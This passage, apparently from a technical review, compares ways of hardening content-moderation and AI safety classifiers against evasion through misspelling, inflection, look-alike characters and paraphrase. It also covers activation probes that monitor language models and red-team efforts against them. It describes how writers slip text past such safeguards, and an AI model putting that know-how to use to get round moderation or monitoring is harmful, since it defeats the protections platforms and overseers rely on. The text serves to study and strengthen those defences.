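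The bigger limitation is that the models answered quiz questions rather than classifying posts. A model has to recognise "Japan" to name its capital, whereas a filter can often judge a post from the words around the altered one. But a forum post may provide less context than a complete question. The losses are therefore better evidence of which changes make text hard to read than of how often a filter would miss the altered text.

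### Why a filter may fail where its reader succeeds

A filter and the model that reads the same text may split a word differently. With the misspelled *saatdeki*, for example, a model that uses BLOOM's tokenizer gets a token for "hour", while a filter that uses Llama-3.2's has to combine two tokens to recover "hour". Altıntaş and colleagues cite research in which splitting the same text into different tokens changed safety classifiers' verdicts. Those classifiers were therefore keyed to token boundaries in the sense defined earlier, but this doesn't show that boundaries matching morphemes would have been safer.

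A model's size affects how well it handles noisy text, even when the tokenizer stays the same. In the three models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with Llama-3.2's tokenizer, the loss from English noise fell from 0.20 at 300 million parameters to 0.15 at 1 billion and 0.09 at 7 billion. For noise in the other languages, it fell from 0.26 to 0.24 and then 0.14. If a company used the smallest model to guard the largest, the filter would fail on misspellings about twice as often as the model it guarded.

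A small model may also have too few layers. Busigin and Pinter compared 12 models and found that the number of layers a model needs to rebuild a word depends on how it represents the order of the tokens. Models that use the method found in most recent designs needed one to five layers. Models that use an older method, learning a separate vector for each position, needed five to ten. Many classifiers are built on BERT, which uses the older method and has 12 layers in its standard version. If it needed as many layers as those models, it would have few left for deciding whether the text breaks a rule. But BERT can also use the tokens that come after a word, which may make rebuilding the word easier.

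Busigin and Pinter could also predict from the early layers whether the model would process a word correctly. Given a random success and a random failure from ordinary text, their measure ranked the success higher 97% of the time. A filter could in principle use such a measure to send text it is likely to process incorrectly to a larger model. The test covered only English words that the tokenizer normally leaves whole, so it does not show that the measure would work for deliberate misspellings.

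Because of its training data, a filter can judge a text differently from a reader even when no word's form has been changed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) argues that safety classifiers often rely on superficial cues, so their scores can change when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. It proposes training the classifier to give paraphrases the same score.

The last difference is language. A reader may understand dozens of languages, while the filter's developers trained it on a few. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), Meta's Llama Guard supports eight: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. A Polish forum that used it would depend on whatever Polish the model had picked up without safety training in the language.

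### Guard models in many languages

Developers have extended guard models to many more languages since 2025. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the PolyGuard family covers 17 languages and the Qwen3Guard family covers 119. Much of the non-English data is machine-translated from English safety examples.

*CREST* (2025) describes a way to cover 100 languages with training examples in only 13. Its developers sorted the languages into groups and chose one or two with plenty of data from each. They translated their training examples into those 13 languages and used them to train a classifier on top of XLM-R, a multilingual model. The method assumes that what the classifier learns in one language will carry over to the rest of that language's group. This could work well for a topic whose vocabulary XLM-R already handles in all 100 languages, but the classifier is not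 trained on the misspellings and slang of the other 87.

Testing has the same weakness as training. *AprielGuard* (2025) calls the scarcity of good multilingual benchmarks a major limitation of research on moderation. Its developers tested their guard model on English benchmarks that they had machine-translated into eight languages and checked for format and meaning. Such a test can show whether a guard recognises a dangerous request in another language. But machine translation mostly produces standard spelling, with clitics and affixes in their usual places, so a good score is little evidence of how the guard would handle words that people have joined, stretched or misspelled.

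*PL-Guard* uses a more laborious method for Polish, whose nouns and verbs have many forms: a benchmark annotated by hand. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, also relied on local data. Their filter for Singapore covers English, Chinese, Malay and, to some extent, Tamil. An existing OpenAI model converts each text to a vector, which a small classifier then scores. The filter outperformed several commercial and open systems on 17 benchmarks, some local and some in English, and the Singapore government uses it. Tan and colleagues credit these results to good local data and a strong multilingual model, and they did not have to retrain a large model.

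None of these designs separates the effect of morphology from the effect of scarce data. A guard might do worse in Tamil than in English because Tamil words have so many forms, because it was trained on so little Tamil, because its developers translated the examples badly, or because the benchmark misses what people in Tamil Nadu find offensive. A benchmark in a single language can't separate these causes either, since it has no other language for comparison. Even a gain from local data, like that of Tan and colleagues, could come from new word forms, local slang or examples that better match the rules.

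The amount of data available in a language may matter a good deal. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2024 finding that chatbots were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little data as in those with plenty, even when nobody was trying to provoke it. But many languages with little data also have complicated words, and the comparison does not separate the effect of one from the effect of the other.

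To separate the effects of word structure and scarce data, an experimenter would have to use equal amounts of data from languages with very different word structures, both to train the underlying language model and to teach the filter what to flag. Altıntaş and colleagues have already trained models on equal amounts of Turkish and Italian, and they have released all 14. Someone could turn each model into a filter using the same number of labelled posts in both languages, then test it on posts with equally many errors. If Turkish posts still got through more often, and the difference shrank with byte-level tokens, scarce data could not be the whole explanation.

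## Morpheme-aware filters compared with other remedies

If a classifier's training data include too few forms of a word, its developers can collect more examples. They can also add a morpheme-aware filter, which reduces all the forms to one and leaves the classifier less to learn.

### From text to verdict

Suppose somebody posts "the MUFFINS’ wrappers" on the baking forum, with capitals and a curly apostrophe. A morpheme-aware filter would process it like this:

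1. *Normalize.* The program replaces variant characters with standard ones, giving "the muffins' wrappers".
2. *Analyse.* It divides each word into morphemes or replaces it with its base form. "Muffins'" becomes "muffin" plus markers for the plural and the possessive.
3. *Classify.* A word list or a trained classifier gives a verdict on the result.

Let N be the normalizer, A the analyser and C the classifier. The filter's verdict on a text s is

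F(s) = C(A(N(s))).

If the first two steps give the same output for s and s′, so that A(N(s)) = A(N(s′)), then F(s) = F(s′) however bad the classifier is. A writer therefore can't evade the filter with a change that these steps undo completely.

However, the classifier can't distinguish texts that the first two steps have merged, even if they mean different things. For example, removing capitals merges "Polish" with "polish". A filter that bans muffins works almost as well without the plural, but a filter for threats may need verb tenses to separate plans from reports of past events. Some designs therefore keep the grammatical information as extra symbols, but then a grammatical change to the text can still affect the verdict.

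### Base-Inflection Encoding

*Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing this design, though it did not involve filters. The team, which is separate from the developers of LionGuard 2, wanted to help people whose English has non-standard inflections, such as second-language speakers and speakers of Singapore English. Most readers easily understand "two muffin", but language models can be surprisingly sensitive to such changes.

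The BITE method first labels each word with its part of speech. It then replaces inflected nouns, verbs and adjectives with their base forms, each followed by a symbol for the inflection. For example, "took" becomes "take" plus a past-tense symbol. An ordinary subword tokenizer can't make this change because it can only divide the existing letters, and "took" doesn't contain "take". BITE passes the result to such a tokenizer, which splits any words that aren't in its vocabulary.

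Tan and colleagues trained BERT with and without BITE on two tasks. In MultiNLI, the model labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD 2.0, it answers questions about a passage or indicates that the passage has no answer. They then ran Morpheus, a program that altered the inflections in the test sentences, searching for versions that each model would get wrong. This program is unrelated to the 2026 Turkish tokenizer of the same name.

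The table gives scores on ordinary text and then on altered text. The scores are accuracy for MultiNLI and F1 for SQuAD.

| Model | MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | MultiNLI, unfamiliar kinds of text | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.44 → 58.70 | 83.59 → 59.75 | 72.75 → 59.32 |
| BERT with BITE | 83.01 → 76.11 | 83.50 → 76.64 | 72.71 → 69.23 |
| BERT, adversarial fine-tuning | 83.86 → 83.87 | 83.86 → 75.77 | 74.45 → 68.23 |
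| BERT with BITE, extra training | 82.21 → 81.05 | 83.36 → 81.04 | 73.69 → 70.66 |

On familiar kinds of text, BITE cut the loss on MultiNLI from 24.7 points to 6.9, but it lowered the score on ordinary sentences by 0.4 points. On SQuAD, it cut the loss from 13.4 points to 3.5.

The last two rows compare BITE with *adversarial fine-tuning*, which is further training on altered examples. These examples made the training set about four times as large. To keep the comparison fair, the BITE model also had an extra round of training, but only on ordinary text. Adversarial fine-tuning removed the loss on the kinds of text it had covered. On unfamiliar kinds, the fine-tuned model still lost 8.1 points, while the BITE model lost 2.3. Performance on unfamiliar text matters for filters because developers can't collect examples of every kind of text people will post.

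BITE did not remove the loss completely, partly because its inflection symbols still change when the inflection does. When Tan and colleagues replaced them all with one meaningless symbol, accuracy on altered MultiNLI sentences rose from 76.11 to 80.17, while accuracy on ordinary sentences fell slightly, from 83.01 to 82.28. That drop would probably be acceptable in a filter that mainly has to detect what a text is about. Translation into German, which depends more on grammar, lost about 1.5 points on ordinary text on a standard quality measure.

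The other cause was that altered grammar misled the program that labels parts of speech. In "it could turns out even better", the program labelled "turns" as a singular noun, so BITE left the word as it was. Misspellings also caused labelling errors.

The experiment is good evidence that the second step works on changes to inflections, which BITE was built to handle. But it tested no other kind of change and no safety filter. An evader who found that "muffins" no longer got through would try a misspelling such as "mufin".

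### Morphology in filters for comments and tweets

A brief search of preprints found no safety filter that was both built on morphemes and tested against evasion, though it may have missed one. Several filters use morphology in some way.

Klemen, Krsnik and Robnik-Šikonja (2020), in *Enhancing deep neural networks with morphological information*, trained filters for offensive comments in Arabic, English, Greek, Korean, Slovene and Turkish. They gave some of the filters extra information about each word, such as its part of speech, gender or tense, though only the part of speech was available for Korean. Most of the differences in F1 between filters with and without this information were below 0.010, and none was statistically significant. The comparison could have missed a small benefit, because it used only five training runs per version and a strict threshold for significance.

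One possible reason is that BERT, the basis of their better filters, already learns much of this information from ordinary training. Another is that spotting an insult requires little grammar. The same kind of information did help BERT in a separate task, working out the grammatical structure of sentences, when people had checked it. The benefit almost disappeared when a program supplied the information, as in the comment filters.

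These filters still received the original words alongside the grammatical information, whereas a morpheme-aware filter would replace "muffins" with "muffin". Klemen and colleagues also tested only ordinary comments. Their result suggests that morphology adds little when nobody is trying to evade the filter, which is consistent with BITE, since BITE also made almost no difference on ordinary text.

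Arabic filters come closer to the full design. Mubarak and colleagues processed tweets with Farasa, an Arabic segmentation program, before training their classifiers, the best of which had an F1 score of 83.2%. They didn't test the same model with and without segmentation, so the score doesn't show whether segmentation helped. They also cite a classifier for Arabic YouTube comments that improved when its developers reduced words to their stems.

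Husain prepared the text even more heavily, including by converting dialect words to standard Arabic, and reached 89.82% for offensive language. The system came first in one part of a shared competition and third in another. Such preparation can be part of a competitive filter, but none of these scores measures resistance to evasion.

### A newer tokenizer for Turkish

BITE depends on an English dictionary and rules for English inflections. Newer systems can learn to find morpheme boundaries in other languages. *Morpheus*, the Turkish tokenizer, uses a neural network to estimate the probability that a morpheme ends at each gap between two letters. The network learned from word divisions that another program produced without human annotation.

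*Morpheus* has an F1 score of 0.61 on MorphScore, which measures how well tokens match morphemes. Byte-level BPE, the kind of tokenizer GPT-2 introduced, scores 0.44. *Morpheus* does best on words with rare roots, dividing 14 of 20 correctly, while the best ordinary subword tokenizer divided nine correctly. This is promising for filters because classifiers have had the least chance to learn rare words.

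The tokenizer does worse when a suffix changes the end of a noun, as in *kitabı*. It correctly splits *köpeğim* ("my dog"), from *köpek*, into köpeğ·im, but the first token doesn't match *köpek*. A filter would need either both spellings or enough training to connect them. The tokenizer also breaks up the noun in *çiçeğin* ("the flower's"), giving çi·çe·ğin.

The rival TurkishTokenizer does restore *köpek*, but it also rewrites suffixes. It turns *saatlerde* ("at the hours") into saat·lar·da, which decodes to a word that doesn't exist. That would be a serious fault in a chatbot, which has to write correct Turkish, but a filter only has to classify the post, so it can use a rewritten copy and leave the original unchanged.

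*Morpheus* also produces a vector for each word, and its training pulls together the vectors of related forms, such as *kitap* ("book"), *kitaplar* ("books") and *kitabımız* ("our book"). In a test of ranking words from the same root near the top, using 1,664 words from 120 roots, it scored a mean average precision of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. A general multilingual model scored 0.72 and a Turkish version of BERT 0.38, but neither had been trained for this task, so the comparison favours *Morpheus*.

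The vectors contain almost no information about grammatical case and little about number, though a forum that bans books could filter posts without either. But vectors organised around roots may also put *kitapçı* ("bookseller") close to *kitap* ("book"). A word's vector is also the same in every sentence, so a filter would need something else to judge context.

The tokenizer produces 30% more tokens than byte-level BPE for the same text, which makes a classifier slower. In a test with small language models given equal computing power, the model using this tokenizer was slightly worse at predicting text (1.451 bits per character against 1.411, where lower is better), but it had processed less text because its tokens were shorter. None of these tests involved a safety filter, so it is still unknown whether better boundaries would make one harder to evade.

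### What morphological analysis leaves unsolved

An analyser needs spelling it can recognise. *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)* (Raja, 2026) describes a Tamil tokenizer that uses 11,974 roots, 266 suffixes and a set of grammatical rules. On 483,313 different words from Wikipedia, it could not match 9% to its vocabulary or rules and split them into syllables or letters. Most of these were names, foreign words or technical terms. The test left out words that occurred only once or twice, which make up most of the different words in Tamil Wikipedia. The tokenizer would probably fail more often on forum posts, since people write them less carefully than encyclopedia articles.

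A neural analyser can divide words whose roots are in no dictionary. It might correctly split "mufins" into mufin·s, but this doesn't connect "mufin" with "muffin". Still, once moderators notice "mufin" and add it to the list, the filter also catches "mufins" and "mufin's". In Turkish, where a noun can have dozens of forms, one entry could cover many of them. The evader would then need a new misspelling each time, not just a new ending.

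One written form can also have several analyses. Suppose a Hebrew recipe forum bans onions. "Onion" is spelled *bcl*, where *c* stands for the letter tsade. The written word *bclm* can be bcl·m ("their onion"), b·clm ("in the image") or b·cl·m ("in their shadow"). An analyser may choose the wrong one, and a short forum post gives it little context.

The filter could instead flag a word if any of its analyses contains a banned morpheme. Nobody could then exploit the analyser's wrong choices, but every mention of an image could trigger a false alarm. Sending ambiguous cases to a classifier that reads the whole sentence would be a sensible compromise.

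Many languages also lack the necessary tools. BITE needs a program that labels parts of speech, which in turn needs annotated text. The alternative is to write rules by hand, and Raja estimates that a version for Kannada or Telugu, which are related to Tamil, would take about a week. However, the Tamil evaluation mainly counts tokens and does not compare the divisions with ones that linguists have checked. A week may be enough to build something that divides most words, but a reliable analyser may take longer. Programs that learn boundaries from plain text need less annotation but still need plenty of text, and *Morpheus* used about 10 gigabytes.

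Dialects make this harder. Arabic segmenters, for example, make several times as many errors on them as on the standard language.

Defenders of morpheme-aware filters have no good answer to the objection that writers can paraphrase, because a paraphrase contains different morphemes. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) reports that sentences with euphemisms got toxicity scores similar to or lower than those of sentences with the plain words. At most, defenders can say that paraphrase has drawbacks for the writer too, because some readers won't understand the new expression and others may take it literally.

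### Character normalization

Normalization is the first step of a morpheme-aware filter, but it can also be used alone. A common version is the Unicode standard NFKC, which converts "²" to "2" and circled letters to plain ones. This removes most decorative lettering before the classifier receives the text. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, which is why it handled such lettering much better than the other tokenizers Altıntaş and colleagues tested.

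Normalizing ordinary text loses little information. In the *Morpheus* tests, tokenizers that applied NFKC and tidied spaces reproduced all but 1.3% of 5,000 lines exactly. The differences were in things like superscripts and repeated spaces, which rarely affect whether a post breaks the rules.

NFKC does not change the Cyrillic letter "а" because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the identical-looking Latin "a". To catch "muffin" spelled with a foreign letter, a filter needs a separate table of look-alikes. It also needs a way to recognise genuine Russian, which the table would otherwise garble.

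A more ambitious normalizer also restores standard spelling. *Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (2026) gives some idea of how this affects a real filter. It ran an OpenAI moderation model on 18,373 sentences by internet users, in both their original and standard forms. The verdict changed for only 385 sentences, or 2.1%. The share flagged rose from 7.02% to 7.63%, a net increase of about 110 sentences, so the model must have flagged about 250 sentences only after normalization and about 135 only before it.

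The study doesn't compare the verdicts with human judgments, so we can't tell whether the 250 are misses that normalization corrected or new false alarms. The sentences also came from general collections of online writing, and a writer trying to evade the model would choose spellings more likely to change its verdict. Undoing disguised spellings made much more difference for a small Polish classifier on deliberately altered text, where it prevented two-thirds of the verdict changes.

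Spelling correction can also remove what a filter should catch. Mubarak and colleagues found that Arabic speakers often insult people by altering a letter or two of a name. One such change turns the name of the broadcaster Al Jazeera into "the pig". A normalizer that restored the usual spelling would remove the insult before the classifier ran. A filter can reduce this risk by checking both the original and corrected text and flagging the post if either breaks the rules, but it would then raise more false alarms.

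### Byte-level models

A byte-level model needs no dictionary, annotated text or list of suffixes, so developers can use it for any language. Changing one letter also leaves the tokens for the other letters unchanged. This probably explains why ByT5 did relatively well on Turkish misspellings, and why Lees and colleagues' byte-level toxicity classifier lost less accuracy than competing classifiers on comments with replaced letters.

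But bytes don't help with every visual similarity. The Latin "a" is one byte, while its Cyrillic lookalike is two bytes, neither of which matches it. Like a subword model, a byte-level model has to learn from examples that the two letters look alike. ByT5 was no better than average on decorative letters, and slightly worse on English contractions and on words with spaces between their letters.

Despite its name, byte-level BPE merges bytes into subword tokens, so its low MorphScore is not evidence about models that read one byte at a time.

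A byte-level classifier also has to learn that "muffins" is a form of "muffin". It helps that both words begin with the same six tokens, but "took" and "take" begin with only one token in common. BITE gives the classifier the connection between a word's forms directly.

### Training on varied tokenizations

Developers can also keep their subword tokenizer and vary how it splits words during training. "Muffin" might appear whole in one example, as muff·in in the next and as m·uffin in another. This is meant to teach the classifier to give a text the same score however the tokenizer divides it.

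Steger and colleagues tested this approach with Llama-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on a game with questions about the letters in words, such as whether a word contains a certain letter. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was 94.0% with canonical tokens but fell to 64.2% when they split the same questions into tokens at random.

Varying the tokens during fine-tuning removed most of this loss. The model lost 4.8 to 11.7 points with light variation, depending on how the researchers chose the divisions, and at most 0.6 with heavier variation. Accuracy with canonical tokens stayed between 92.8% and 96.2%. The trained model takes no more compute to run.

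The loss of 29.8 points is unusually large because the game is about letters, which are obscured when text is split into tokens. Steger and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama-8b, on six ordinary multiple-choice tasks, giving it ten solved examples with canonical tokens. With random divisions, its scores fell by between 1.9 and 7.4 points. A filter's task is more like these tasks than the letter game, so its losses might be closer to this range.

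How the divisions are chosen also matters. An earlier method repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones, so it can divide "revolution" into re·vol·ution only if the vocabulary contains "revol" or "volution". Steger and colleagues wrote versions that are equally likely to choose any division with a given number of cuts.

The difference was clearest when the test used the most damaging division a search could find instead of a random one. The model with ordinary fine-tuning then got 6.1% right, while one trained on evenly chosen divisions got 69.6%. Average losses can therefore greatly understate what a determined adversary could achieve, for the same reason that a filter's miss rate is a poor measure of evasion.

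They also proved that, in a simplified one-layer model, up to k token changes can alter the output by at most an amount proportional to √k, so allowing four times as many changes only doubles the limit. They found that varied training gave different divisions of a word more similar vectors, but they didn't prove that it lowers the limit.

The main problem for a safety filter is that writers change letters but can't choose tokens, so a classifier trained this way could still pass "mufin". Varied training might help indirectly by training the classifier on short pieces, such as "m" and "uf", that appear in both "muffin" and "mufin". The main experiments used questions with unchanged letters, so this possibility remains largely untested.

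### Using the guarded model's activations

When a language model reads the text, an activation probe can use that model's own interpretation of it. The probe's input is the model's *activations*, the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes from Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each token's vector xⱼ by a learned set of weights w and averages the results over all n tokens:

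f(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ.

Averaging token scores can hide one important word in a long text. Suppose the banned word scores 20 and every other token scores 0. The average is 2 in a ten-token message but 0.02 in a thousand-token one. DeepMind's researchers therefore also tried designs that use the highest score instead of the average. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, averaged over a short moving window during training so that a single misleading token would be less likely to cause a false alarm.

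Probes should be able to handle oddly divided words, because language models usually rebuild a word from its tokens in their early layers and DeepMind's probes use a middle layer. A probe also works from the same tokens as the model it monitors, so a mismatch between tokenizers can't make it miss something the model understands.

Probes are also cheap. DeepMind's best ones performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error rate was even lower when the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini, though the error bars were wide. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that such small classifiers are easy to retrain when the underlying model changes.

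Anthropic's system combines the two approaches differently. A probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which uses both a probe and a separate classifier. The probe and classifier worked better together than either did alone, apparently because they pick up different signals. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and none found a single method that reliably produced detailed answers to all the forbidden questions.

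That is the most impressive result for any of these remedies, and unlike most of the others, it comes from people trying to evade a filter. But it applies to the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probe contributed or how the system would handle a particular misspelling.

DeepMind's results are a reason for caution about probes. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the improved designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. A probe may fail to use information in the activations because its training examples could be classified without it.

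Probes are also of limited use on a forum whose readers are people. Moderators could run every post through a language model with a probe attached, but the probe can catch only what the model decodes, so it could miss a post whose spelling only the members recognise.

### Remedies compared

The table gives estimates of how much each remedy would add to an ordinary subword classifier. E marks an estimate based on an experiment with that remedy and that kind of change, and R marks one based only on reasoning about how the remedy works. Morphological analysis here means the second step alone, without a normalizer.

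| Remedy | Inflection | Clitic | Spacing | Misspelling | Look-alike characters | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and spelling normalization | None (R) | Little (R) | Some (R) | Some (E) | Large (E) | None (R) |
| Morphological analysis | Large (E) | Large (R) | Little (R) | Little (R) | None (R) | None (R) |
| Training on altered text | Large (E) | Some (R) | Some (R) | Large (E) | Some (R) | Some (R) |
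| Byte-level model | Little (E) | None (E) | None (E) | Some (E) | None (E) | None (R) |
| Training on varied tokenizations | Little (R) | Little (R) | Some (R) | Some (R) | Little (R) | None (R) |
| Activation probe | Some (R) | Some (R) | Some (R) | Some (R) | Some (R) | Some (R) |

Only ten of the 36 estimates rest on experiments, and most of those experiments used quizzes or reading tasks. Researchers tested actual filters only in the misspelling column, for the Polish normalizer, training on altered comments and the byte-level classifier. The evidence on look-alikes comes from decorative letters, which are easier to normalize than letters borrowed from another alphabet.

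The large estimate for clitics assumes that the analyser handles the language well, which is more likely for English or standard Arabic than for an Arabic dialect. The row for probes assumes that the guarded model understands the altered text. If it doesn't, the probe will probably fail, but the model probably won't give a useful answer either.
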